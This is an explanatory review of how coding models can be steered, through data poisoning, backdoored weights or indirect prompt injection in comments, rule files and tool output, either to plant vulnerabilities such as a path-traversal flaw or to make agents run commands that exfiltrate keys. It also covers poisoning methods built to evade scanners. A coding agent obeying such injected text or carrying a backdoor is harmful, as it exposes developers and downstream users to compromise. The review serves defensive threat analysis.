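# Planted vulnerabilities in AI-written code, compared with attacks that make a coding agent run commands

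## Two harms a steered coding model can do

A coding model is a language model that generates code. Most people use one through a coding assistant, a product that gives developers access to the model and determines what text the model receives. A coding agent is an assistant that can also edit files, run commands and use other tools. Its commands run in an execution environment, which is the laptop, container or build server where the agent works, including the files, credentials and network access available there.

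Someone who gains influence over a coding model, or "steers" it, can do harm with it in two ways. The first is a planted vulnerability. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property, such as the rule that customers see only their own invoices. It is planted if someone deliberately caused a coding model to write it. The program works as asked, but everyone who installs it also gets the flaw. The second is direct execution, in which a coding agent itself runs a harmful command in its execution environment while the developer is still waiting for an answer.

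An attacker can steer a coding model during training through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker can also leave the model unchanged and manipulate the text it reads, which requires no access to the company that built it.

### What goes into the model

When a developer types one sentence to a coding agent, the model receives pages of text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what this text contains in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. It begins with a system message, the definitions of the tools that the model may request, and general instructions for the particular model. It then describes the sandbox, the restricted environment that limits what the agent's shell commands can read, change or contact. (Tools that the user adds from other suppliers run outside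 the sandbox.) After that, it includes any developer instructions from the user's configuration file, "user instructions" from several sources, and a note of the current folder. The developer's sentence comes last. Each message has a role, and the roles in order of priority are system, developer, user and assistant.

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* lists the contents of any AGENTS.md file in the repository, the shared store of a project's code, among the layers above the developer's request. AGENTS.md is an instruction file, which an assistant loads for guidance on things like the project's naming conventions and test commands. In Bolin's account, the bundle containing these instructions has the user role, the same as the typed request. A line that another contributor committed to the project can therefore have the same rank as the developer's own words.

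Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, works in a similar way. According to Anthropic's documentation, it loads the CLAUDE.md files in the current folder and the folders above it when a session starts, and loads those in subfolders once it opens a file there. Teams share these files through version control. The first time a project's instruction file imports a file from outside the working folder, Claude Code asks the user for approval, to protect against files that other people commit to a shared project. The documentation also describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", so the agent may not follow a security rule written in one.

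The agent searches for everything else. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of eleven coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code. The agents find code with plain text search, file-name patterns and code parsers. None uses vector embeddings, the usual technique for retrieving text by similarity of meaning. A text search returns any text that matches, regardless of who wrote it.

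The model's input also keeps growing. At each step the model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop is small, taking 18 lines of code in the research prototype that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes. But Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and each result adds new text to the prompt.

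*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) treats the user's request, the system prompt as the developer configured it, and the user's private settings as trusted, and anything from the working repository or command output as untrusted. It lists five places where an attacker's text could appear, which together make up most of what a working agent reads: the README, AGENTS.md, project "skill" files (reusable prompt templates), comments in source code, and tool output.

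### Why the model cannot tell whose instruction it is reading

Indirect prompt injection is the placing of instructions in outside content that a model reads and may follow as if its user had given them. It looks similar to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved SQL injection with queries that keep the command and the data in separate slots, so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no such repair exists for language models, because a model has no separate slots and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with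 privileges that an outsider can talk into using them.

*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) expresses the same point in symbols. D is the text that the developer wrote, and U is the untrusted text (imported files, pasted snippets and the output of other tools). The assistant draws its completion from π(· | D ∪ U), where π is the model's probability distribution over continuations. The problem is that the union does not record whether a given line came from D or U.

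Role labels are supposed to supply that record. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the labels do so. They wrapped identical stretches of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, so that the classifier could learn only the trace left by the label. Then they ran it on a short conversation about gardening, where its results depended on style and hardly at all on the labels. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85 percent with correct labels, 83 percent with no labels, and 85 percent with every passage labelled as the user's.

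This kind of probing needs access to a model's internals, so the direct evidence covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many injections fail, and the failure rate varies a great deal with the model and the wording. But Ye and colleagues think models refuse mostly because they recognise familiar attacks, and a model that relies on recognition has little other protection when the wording is new.

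### One request, followed twice

Suppose a small company sells a customer portal that other firms install on their own servers. One of its developers tells a coding model to "add a file-upload page". Months ago, a colleague copied sample code into the project that had an attacker's instruction in one of its comments.

**The omitted check.** The comment steers the model towards a page that saves each file under whatever name the sender gave it, without checking that the file stays inside the upload folder. This flaw is called path traversal and is listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types. The developer uploads a photograph and it appears where it should. The automated tests upload a small document and pass, because nobody wrote a test with a hostile file name. A colleague skims the change and merges it, the company ships the next version,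 and its customers install it, with no losses so far.

Seven months later a stranger notices the page, uploads a file whose name places it where the server will run it, and takes over the server. The upload harms the customer who runs the server and the people whose documents are stored on it. The developer who typed the request may never hear of them. There were many chances to stop the flaw in review, in testing and before release. The last chance was for the customer to install a corrected version, which required someone to find the flaw before the attacker used it.

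Code can work and still be unsafe without any attacker's involvement. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports on 44 professional developers who did programming tasks with and without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, but none of them produced a fully secure implementation, with or without it, although they knew that security would count. An attacker who has a check left out on purpose is hiding it among many left out by mistake.

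In the second case, the developer gives the same request to an agent. While finding out how the project handles files, the agent opens the sample code, and this time the comment leads the model to request a command that looks like a routine setup step. The harness runs it with the developer's privileges. Within a few seconds, the command reads an access key for the company's cloud storage and sends it to a machine that the attacker controls. The agent then writes a correct upload page, including the check, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the code.

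Here the harm occurs when the key leaves the machine. The victims are the company and anyone whose data the key unlocks. The last chance to stop the command is after the model requests it and before the harness runs it. At that point, a permission rule, a human asked to approve the command or a sandbox without network access could still stop it. Afterward, the company can only cancel the key, if it notices. Bouras and colleagues rate running shell commands as the broadest power an agent has, because an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install packages. David C advises planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

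The two harms can overlap. In the opening example of the paper by Bouras and colleagues, a doctored test prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, and an agent writes the attacker's key into the source code. If the change is accepted, the attacker can later forge login tokens. The agent acted during the session, but it left a planted vulnerability in the code, and no secret had to leave the machine. The type of risk therefore depends on whether the damage comes from the command or from the code that remains, not on whether an agent is involved.

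### Vulnerable code, malicious code and a compromised tool

News reports and even security advice often run these together.

A vulnerability does harm only if someone exploits it, whereas malicious code does harm when it runs. The flawed upload page could run for years without hurting anyone, and the person who finds it could be the attacker who planted it, a member of a rival gang or a researcher who reports it. Most of the definitions of malicious code in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, depend on intent, describing the code as software "intended to perform an unauthorized process" with an adverse impact. Public databases also distinguish the two. Douglas (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, explains that known vulnerabilities have identifiers beginning with CVE, while malicious packages have identifiers beginning with MAL.

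A planted vulnerability is hard to classify as either malicious code or an honest mistake. Someone put it there on purpose, which would make it malicious under the broadest of the definitions that NIST collects. But it behaves like an accidental flaw, and nothing in the code shows the intent. Douglas recommends waiting at least three days before installing a new package version, because most malicious packages are classified within that time. That wait would not have protected the portal's customers from a flaw that looked like an honest mistake.

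A compromised coding tool can give a developer flawed code even when the model wrote sound code. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, built two attacks on people who ask ChatGPT for code in a web browser. In one, the attacker has stolen the victim's password and edits Custom Instructions, an account setting whose text ChatGPT adds to every prompt. This is steering, because the model itself writes the flaw. Ryu and colleagues found that, as of June 2025, changing the setting triggered no notification. The other attack uses a malicious browser extension, which can alter the prompt before it reaches ChatGPT or swap the code in the reply. If the extension swaps only the code, training the model to resist bad instructions would not help, because the model never received any.

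### How one flaw reaches many systems

The software supply chain is the code, packages, tools and services used to build and deliver software. Generated code enters it when a developer copies code from a chat window into an editor, or when an agent writes directly to the project's files. It then goes through the same review, build and release as code that a person typed, and usually nobody downstream can tell which lines came from a model. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed AI-written code as a possible supply-chain risk. It observed that benchmarks for coding models often test whether code works but not whether it is secure, and that larger organisations would cope better than those short of money and staff.

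The portal in the example has perhaps a few hundred customers. The upload page could instead belong to a library, a package of reusable code that other programmers build into their own products. The maintainer would publish it to a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python), and automated builds would download it. Programs that use the library would then contain the flaw, as would programs that depend on them, whose developers may never have heard of the library. Munir and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Zimmermann and others in which a single popular package could reach more than 100,000 dependents. Not every program containing the flaw would be open to attack, since one that never calls the upload function is unlikely to be at risk.

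Vulnerabilities in shared components lower in the software stack can affect even more systems. On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities that could, under certain conditions, let a stranger run code on a server. The fixes protect a site only after someone installs them. Borek and Linksvayer write in OpenSSF's *Guest Blog* that PHP runs roughly 70 percent of the websites whose server-side language is known.

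Direct execution starts on the machine or machines that run an agent on the poisoned text, but it can still reach the supply chain. If the stolen key had been one a maintainer uses to publish a library, the attacker could have released a malicious version under the maintainer's name without needing the model to write anything.

### What the comparison turns on

The example rests on several assumptions. One is that the steering worked both times, though getting a model to leave out a line may be easier or harder than getting it to run a suspicious command. Another is that the model would have included the check without an attack. It remains unclear how often models omit such checks on their own, and whether anyone could then show that a particular omission was planted. The example also assumes that review and testing missed the flaw and that no permission rule caught the command, but the likelihood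 of each failure is an open question.

A planted flaw in a popular library may give an attacker access to thousands of servers, but the attacker has to wait, find the servers that run it, and reach them before a patch or a competitor does. A stolen key gives access to much less, but does so immediately. Which would a criminal prefer, and would a government's intelligence service choose differently? For those paying for protection, how much does a defence against one risk reduce the other? A sandbox, for example, can keep a stolen key from being sent out, but it can't restore a check that is missing from the code.

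## Which threat models take planted vulnerabilities seriously

A threat model states the attacker's goal, what the attacker controls, and what security researchers assume to be safe. Two competent people can study the same coding assistant and disagree about whether the missing check or the stolen key is worse because they assumed different attackers.

Ryu and colleagues, who studied the account thief and the malicious browser extension, spell all of this out. Their attacker wants ChatGPT to write code with a known type of weakness and wants the victim to miss it. The attacker controls one account or one extension, and has no access to OpenAI's training data or models. Ryu and colleagues exclude attacks on encrypted network traffic, which they consider too difficult. They assume that the provider is "honest-but-vulnerable", so it plants no flaws itself but may protect account settings badly.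 They also assume that the victim practises "vibe coding", trusting the model's code and using it with little review.

Munir and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a fragment of text that a coding assistant will read. The attacker could post a forum answer, add a comment to a library, commit a file to a shared repository, or supply text that another tool passes along. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. Munir and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model writes code with at least one weakness of medium severity or worse, even if nobody could exploit it in a running system. They assume that no security review catches the flaw before release.

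Bouras and colleagues assume nearly the same attacker, someone who can get text into a repository or a tool's output, but in their threat model the attacker succeeds when the agent takes an action the user did not request. They assume that the attacker cannot alter the harness or the permissions it stores. Their defence checks each tool call against those permissions. They acknowledge that an attacker can still use an injection to misuse a permission the agent legitimately holds. For example, an agent with permission to write the upload page can leave out the security check. A defence could therefore block every forbidden command and still let the planted vulnerability through.

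A threat model's assumptions about what is safe deserve as much attention as the attacker. In the portal example, the attacker who wanted the check left out would probably fail if the company paid a specialist to review every page that accepts files. The attacker who wanted the cloud storage would get little if the company's agents ran in containers that held no keys.

### Who the attacker could be

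Four kinds of attacker could plant a vulnerability through a coding model, and they need very different things.

| Adversary | What the adversary must control | What the adversary can leave alone | Whose code the adversary can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoner | Some of the code or text that a model maker collects for training | The finished model, and the victim's accounts and machine | Potentially anyone who uses the resulting model |
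| Supplier or modifier of weights | The model's trained parameters, and a way to get people to use that copy | The victim's requests, project files and accounts | Anyone who uses that copy of the model |
| Author of outside text | A comment, file, web page or tool output that the assistant reads | The model, its training data and the developer's own request | Each developer whose assistant reads the text |
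| Insider or account thief | Legitimate or stolen access to account settings, a browser or a shared project | The model, its training data and the provider's systems | The account holder, or the team that shares the project |

The sources disagree about how much a data poisoner has to control. Munir and colleagues say that poisoning requires access to the pipeline for training or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower task). But coding models learn mostly from public repositories. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, a 2024 CSET report by Ji, Jun and colleagues, cites other researchers' warning that an attacker could easily put harmful files in those repositories.

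Shenao Yan, a doctoral student at the University of Connecticut, helped invent a poisoning technique called CodeBreaker. He says in Dark Reading's *Researchers Highlight How Poisoned LLMs Can Suggest Vulnerable Code* (2024) that people who assemble fine-tuning data typically choose repositories by their star ratings on GitHub. As few as 600 stars can put a project among the top 5,000 in Python, and promotion services can inflate the count. So a poisoner may not need access to anyone's pipeline, but can't be certain the attack will work, because a model maker might never collect the files or might filter them out.

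An attacker who changes the weights directly has more control over the model but still has to persuade people to use it instead of better-known ones. Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, drew attention to BadSeek, an open-weight model whose maker trained it to insert backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, into some of the code it writes. Ryu and colleagues point out that an attacker could also run a chat service on a malicious model and attract users through advertising and search results.

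An insider may not need a model to plant a vulnerability. A commenter on Schneier's post brought up xz Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux. In February 2024, an account named "Jia Tan" introduced a backdoor into its code. A coding model is useful to an insider mainly as cover, because colleagues who find the flaw may blame the model.

Ryu and colleagues criticize much earlier research for assuming unusual attackers. They object to studies in which the model's provider is malicious, and to studies of jailbreaking, in which users try to get around a model's safety rules. In jailbreaking the attacker and the target are often the same person, which makes it hard to see who else gets hurt. They say research on poisoning and backdoors often assumes insider access or privileged control. They prefer to start with ordinary criminals, and they cite evidence that such people can get the access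 they need. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that attackers used valid accounts in 26 percent of the incidents it responded to in 2023. One campaign that tampered with legitimate browser extensions affected at least 3.2 million users.

The complaint is fair to research that assumes a malicious provider. It is less fair to data poisoning, if Yan is right about how easily a repository gets noticed. Ryu and colleagues also provide evidence about access, but they say much less about motive. A thief who can read a developer's clipboard and browser pages already has things to steal, and the criminal uses of extensions they list, such as stealing cookies and recording keystrokes, do not include planting vulnerabilities. One attraction they do identify for criminals is that getting a model to write vulnerable code takes much less effort than getting it to write malicious code.

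Some AI developers also consider the possibility that a model could insert flaws of its own accord, without any outside attacker.

### The case that planted vulnerabilities are the graver threat

Programmers worried about tampered tools long before language models. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the classic attack in "Reflections on Trusting Trust", a lecture published in 1984. The attack works through a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run.

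Thompson first changed a compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a second password that only he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so he added another that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself. He could then build this compiler once, install it, and delete both changes from the source. The source code of both the login program and the compiler would then be clean, but every new compiler built with the installed one would still contain the attack. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use tools built by others, so they have to trust whoever built them.

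A coding model resembles Thompson's compiler. Developers can read the request and the resulting code, but nobody can tell what the model will do by reading its billions of parameters. One reader of Schneier's post made the connection to Thompson's lecture and predicted that whatever someone puts into Copilot will end up in all software. Another argued against calling such models "open source", because published weights are closer to machine code.

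Unlike Thompson's backdoor, which appeared in no source file, a planted vulnerability is in the source code, where a careful reviewer can find it. But a steered coding model is not limited to programs the attacker prepared it to recognise, as Thompson's compiler was. It can leave a security check out of a program that did not exist when the attacker began.

Munir and colleagues consider planted vulnerabilities serious because they last. In most research on indirect prompt injection, the attacker wants an unauthorised action or a wrong answer, and a defender can sometimes prevent it by restricting the model's tools. Munir and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a weakness that stays in the victim's code, which they consider harder to intercept and more consequential for the security of everyone downstream. In the portal example, the agent's session takes minutes, but the flaw it leaves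 is still in the code seven months later.

The instructions that steer a coding tool can also persist. Pillar Security (2025), which sells protection for AI systems, announced that attackers could hide instructions in the rule files of two popular coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, to make the tools suggest flawed code. Both vendors replied that users are responsible for reviewing suggestions. According to Pillar, a poisoned rule file affects all later code generation in the project and often survives when someone copies the project to start another. Developers also share rule files in forums, project templates and company collections, so one poisoned file could reach many teams.

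Pillar Security has a commercial interest in this threat, and its announcement overstates the case. It calls the attack undetectable but also advises developers to look for unexpected additions in generated code. A rule file that lasts for months could contain an instruction to run a harmful command as easily as one to omit a check, so the persistence of rule files is a reason to worry about both harms. Only the persistence of the flaw itself supports the view that planted vulnerabilities are worse.

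Flawed code can spread widely even when nobody intends it to. Dark Reading cites a study of 2,560 C++ snippets from Stack Overflow, in which vulnerable code from 69 snippets had been copied into more than 2,800 public projects. An attacker who relied on such copying had to publish the bad code, where scanners and reviewers could find it. Munir and colleagues argue that coding models remove this obstacle, because the attacker can publish an instruction and let the victim's assistant write the flaw. The assistant may also write the flaw differently in each project, which would make the different versions harder to link.

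Poisoning researchers have worked on making the flaw hard to find. David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, helped develop an earlier technique called TrojanPuzzle. He says it showed that an attacker could poison a model with training examples that did not appear to contain malicious code. TrojanPuzzle did not address whether scanners would flag the poisoned model's code. CodeBreaker addresses this by altering vulnerable code so that it still works but the major static analysis tools, which check code without running it, do not report the flaw.

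A company that finds a planted flaw may still take it for a mistake. If an upload page is missing a check, the company will correct the page but may have no reason to look for a poisoned comment or a tampered model. The source then remains and can produce the same flaw again. By contrast, a company that catches its agent sending a key to a stranger knows that it is under attack and will probably look for the text that caused the command.

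A sandbox cannot stop a planted vulnerability from getting out, because the code an agent writes in even the most restricted container still goes into the next release.

The argument is stronger than the evidence for it so far. Munir and colleagues tested open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and their test instructions plainly stated the insecure goal. They did not follow any flaw through review and release. They only hypothesize that their findings extend to the large commercial models most developers use.

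### The case that direct execution is more urgent

Bouras and colleagues do not rank the two harms, but their account of what agents can do gives much of the reason for dealing with direct execution first. They write that attackers most often steer an agent towards running commands, unless something restricts which commands it may run. They cite CurXecute, a flaw that became public in 2025, in which injected text led Cursor to create a configuration file that caused it to run an attacker's code.

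Stealing a key by making a coding agent run commands also benefits the attacker sooner and takes less work than planting a vulnerability, which the attacker must later exploit on a system that runs the company's software.

Suppose each step in an attack succeeds 80 percent of the time. To steal the key in the portal example, the agent must read the comment, the model must request the command, and the harness must run it. The chance that all three happen is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. For the attacker to profit from the missing check, the agent must read the comment, the model must omit the check, the reviewers must miss the omission, the company must ship the page, the attacker must find a customer's server, and the customer must not have corrected the omission by then. The chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent.

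These numbers are invented, and real steps are neither equally likely to succeed nor independent. A flaw in a product with hundreds of customers also gives the attacker hundreds of chances at the later steps. But the longer sequence gives defenders more opportunities to interrupt it and requires an attacker who can wait.

An attacker who can make a coding agent run unrestricted commands could also use them to plant a vulnerability in the source code, and could write the exact flaw instead of relying on the model to produce it. If a chat assistant only writes text, an attacker can steer it into including a flaw in its answer, but the assistant cannot send files anywhere.

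Attackers also get more opportunities for direct execution as developers hand more work to agents. Ji and colleagues warned in 2024 that broad permissions may make coding models more useful but also make them possible routes for an attack. They wrote that companies were working on giving models more autonomy at the time, and coding agents are now ordinary products.

People who worry more about planted vulnerabilities can accept most of this. They reply that permission rules and sandboxes can stop a command today, and a log can show afterwards what the agent ran, but a company can't use any of these to find out whether the code in its last release is missing a security check. On this view, direct execution is the more urgent problem for a company whose agents have access to valuable keys and few restrictions, but it remains unclear which problem does more damage over several years.

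### The case for giving all generated code the same scrutiny

Neal Swaelens, who led the language-model security product at Protect AI, found the poisoning techniques interesting but told Dark Reading that coding models have, in many ways, already been poisoned by the vulnerable code their makers collected from the internet. He thought the greatest current risk was that developers accept a model's output without checking its security. If he is right, deliberate poisoning adds only a little to the vulnerable code already in the training data.

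Ji and colleagues reach a similar position from a policy perspective. They discuss data poisoning, backdoors and indirect prompt injection as real ways to attack a coding model. But they suggest that AI-generated code may simply be a reason for an organisation to give more weight to insecure code from its own internal processes, relative to risks such as "adversarial compromise", rather than a new category of risk. Developers wrote insecure code before they had assistants, and NIST's 2022 guidance on supply-chain risk already lists similar problems. When Ji and colleagues tested models without any attacker, almost half of the generated snippets contained a potentially exploitable bug, although they had chosen prompts likely to produce such bugs.

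They also think that accidental flaws could accumulate. Developers publish generated code in open repositories, and model makers train the next models on those repositories. If the code is insecure, later models may learn to repeat its flaws, which would have some of the same effect as deliberate data poisoning.

The important question for Ji and colleagues is then who should check the code. That job now falls mainly to users, who differ in how much time and money they will spend on it. Ji and colleagues would give more of the work to the companies that build models and coding tools. Model makers could remove known vulnerable code from their training data and test whether the code their models write is secure as well as whether it works. Tool makers could build security checks into their products.

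With this approach, a reviewer doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions. A missing file-name check needs correcting whether an attacker, a tired employee or an ordinary model left it out. Evans, who has invented ways to poison coding models, similarly calls review by people and analysis tools "the best hope for catching vulnerabilities", whatever their origin.

However, equal scrutiny would not necessarily protect equally against both kinds of flaw. A planted flaw is more likely than an accidental one to be somewhere useful to an attacker, and the person who planted it already knows what to look for. Techniques such as CodeBreaker also select for flaws that pass the usual tools, so a review process that catches most accidental flaws could still miss most planted ones. The larger number of accidental flaws is a good reason to check all generated code, but it is little help in judging how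 dangerous each planted flaw is.

A policy of treating all generated code with suspicion depends on reviewers staying suspicious, and Swaelens himself doubts that they will. He expects developers to check closely at first, then come to trust the assistant and approve its suggestions without thinking. Ji and colleagues have a related concern, which they call automation bias. In a 2023 industry survey they cite, 76 percent of 537 technology workers and managers said that AI code was more secure than human code.

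### What OWASP, MITRE and NIST name

Companies often start a threat model from a public catalogue, so it matters whether the catalogue lists a particular harm. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes lists of the ten most serious risks in various kinds of software, including one list for applications that use language models and another for agents.

The 2025 edition of OWASP's language-model list mentions vulnerable code in two places. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* includes a scenario, with no attacker, in which a software company uses a model to write code and may introduce vulnerabilities such as SQL injection. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* lists "Unsafe Code Generation" beside invented legal cases and bad medical information, classifying insecure code as a model error.

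OWASP (2026) replaced that edition in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order. Prompt injection is first, sensitive information disclosure is second, and excessive agency (models having more power to act than they should) is third. Supply chain risks and data and model poisoning follow. Misinformation is seventh, and improper output handling fell from fifth to last.

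None of the ten headings mentions vulnerable code or code execution. Planted vulnerabilities fall under several of them. Prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning cover the ways an attacker might cause one, while the 2025 edition put the resulting code under misinformation and improper output handling. Direct execution fits more easily under excessive agency. That entry moved up from sixth place, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a security company, attributes the rise to real-world use of agents. Poisoning moved down from fourth to fifth.

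The list for agents (OWASP, 2025), released that December, is more direct. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives its fifth entry as "Unexpected Code Execution (RCE)". RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an outsider makes a machine run code of their choosing. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry as covering agents that generate or execute unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review. The word "generate" could include planted vulnerabilities, but the title is about execution, so a hurried reader would probably think of the stolen key.

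MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue, also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS includes running commands as a technique, "Command and Scripting Interpreter", in its Execution category. It also lists techniques for poisoning training data and for prompt injection. These describe how an attacker gains influence over a model, and the reader has to infer that the model could then write flawed code.

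The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's aim. A planted vulnerability would fit under integrity violations, which include making a model produce output that its owner did not intend. The taxonomy explicitly warns that an attacker who hijacks an agent could run arbitrary code in its environment or take data from it.

NIST's 2024 secure-development profile for generative AI comes closest to the position of Ji and colleagues. It does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, because it assumes that developers should check all source code for vulnerabilities before using it. It also recommends that model makers check their training data for signs of poisoning and tampering. However, it does not connect these recommendations to describe how an attacker could deliberately plant vulnerabilities through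 a model.

### Facts that could change the ranking

Several of these disagreements would narrow if researchers knew how often each kind of attack succeeds end to end. Munir and colleagues measured what a model does once it is given the harmful instruction, but not how often an assistant would find the instruction by itself, a developer would accept the code, or the flaw would reach users. If hardly any planted flaws reach users, the case for considering them the more serious threat is much weaker.

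Another unknown is whether reviewers and scanners miss planted flaws more often than accidental ones. If they catch both equally well, Ji and colleagues are right that existing security practice needs more effort but no new category. If they miss planted flaws much more often, that would support the poisoning researchers, because a company could improve its ordinary review and still do little to stop a capable attacker.

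How urgent direct execution is depends on how people set up their agents. An agent with a company's cloud keys, an open network connection and permission to run anything is an obvious target. It would help to know how many agents run under those conditions, and how many run in a sandbox with nothing worth stealing. For planted vulnerabilities, it would help to know how long the flaws survive in released software, and how often the person who planted one exploits it before somebody fixes it.

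The 2026 edition of OWASP's list drew on records of past incidents for the first time. Invicti puts the number of incidents at 7,714. Votes from the security community still largely determine the ranking, and they did not always match the incident records. Prompt injection ranked first, although relatively few recorded incidents involved it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

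Incident records also probably undercount planted vulnerabilities. If an agent sends a secret key to an attacker, the company may find the command in a log and report the incident. But if someone breaks in through a missing security check, investigators will usually attribute it to an ordinary vulnerability, because nothing in the code suggests that anyone steered the model that wrote it. The small number of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that planted vulnerabilities are rare, though it isn't evidence that they are common.

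## How often coding models write vulnerable code without an attacker

The argument for giving all generated code the same scrutiny holds only if attackers add little to the flaws models already write. Whether they do depends on the baseline rate, the share of a model's outputs that are vulnerable when nobody is attacking it. If that rate is low, planted vulnerabilities could make up a much larger part of the total.

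### GitHub Copilot in 2021

In the months after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested how often it wrote vulnerable code. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, they wrote 89 short, unfinished programs and asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each one. About 40 percent of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

The researchers built each scenario around one type of weakness, so that a simple working answer could easily contain it. They then looked for that weakness with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, or by hand where CodeQL could not check for it. They ignored other weaknesses in the same program and did not test whether the code worked or whether anyone could exploit it.

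Results varied widely between scenarios. None of Copilot's 18 programs for a web redirect restricted to one domain was vulnerable. Path traversal, the flaw in the portal's upload page, had some of the worst results. It appeared in 17 of 18 C programs that opened a file named by the user and in all 7 Python programs that unpacked an archive. Pearce and colleagues point out that a model produces the most likely continuation of the text before it, which isn't necessarily the safest.

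### Benchmarks that run the code

A program that doesn't work may look secure only because it does nothing, so newer benchmarks test whether each program works and then attack it. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) contains 392 tasks that each require a model to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server.

In *SecRepoBench*, Shen, Dilgren and colleagues (2025) used existing projects instead. They took 318 places in 27 C and C++ projects where developers had fixed a real vulnerability, removed the code around the fix, and asked a model or agent to fill the gap. The description of the missing code did not mention security. A completion counted as correct if it passed the project's tests, and as secure if the program did not crash on an input that had crashed the vulnerable version.

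| Setup | Correct | Correct and secure | Share of correct code with the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands agent with OpenAI o3 | 76.4% | 53.5% | 30% |
| OpenHands agent with GPT-5 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 36% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% | 50.3% | 32% |
| GPT-5 without an agent | 54.1% | 39.3% | 27% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. About a third of the agents' working code contained the flaw that the developers had once fixed. GPT-5 wrote much more working code as an agent than alone, but a larger share of that code was vulnerable, perhaps because the extra tasks it solved were harder to solve safely. Shen and colleagues also conclude that agents do better mostly because more of their code is correct, and less because it is more secure.

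### Why the rates do not line up

The drop from 40 percent in 2021 to about 30 percent in 2025 is weak evidence of progress, partly because both teams chose tasks where a flaw was likely. Much ordinary code has no security role, so the rate across everything a model writes is presumably lower. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) checked snippets that developers had used in their projects, looking for all types of weakness, but its sample leaves out suggestions that developers rejected.

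The measured rate of vulnerable code also depends on how flaws are detected. On the portal's upload page, a static analysis tool would look for a file name that is taken from the request and written to disk without being checked. It might report a flaw even if another part of the program checks the name. An exploit test would run the program, upload a file with a hostile name and check whether the file lands outside the upload folder. If it does, the flaw is certain, but if it doesn't, a different attack might still work.

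A model has more chances to introduce a vulnerability in a larger task. Suppose a backend has five places where a model could make a security mistake, and the model makes each mistake 5 percent of the time, independently. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A study of single functions, each with one such place, would report 5 percent for the same model.

So, unsurprisingly, some headline figures are far higher. *Is AI Coding Safe?*, from Endor Labs, a company that sells security products, reports that more than 80 percent of model-written code introduces vulnerabilities "in realistic settings". It relies on SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 tasks covering 77 classes of weakness. Scoring errors can also make vulnerability rates look too low. Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* describes a case in which the scoring program counted failed tests without checking which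 ones they were, so it passed a solution that had failed the required security test.

### Flaws that agents copy from existing code

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave the same agent the same task twice and changed only the security of the code already in the project. This avoids the problem of comparing studies. They also tested much newer models.

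The 96 backend tasks combine 24 applications with four programming frameworks. The agent had to write a new application in a folder beside finished ones, which it could read but did not need. The finished applications were secure in one version of the experiment, contained vulnerabilities in another, and were absent in a third. The other experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The agent filled in missing code at the site of a known memory flaw, while similar code elsewhere in the project was either more secure or less secure.

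On the backend tasks, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. Both effects are small. For Claude Opus 5, the drop was 2.1 points, or about 6 of 288 runs. That could be chance, although the results for all three agents moved in the same direction.

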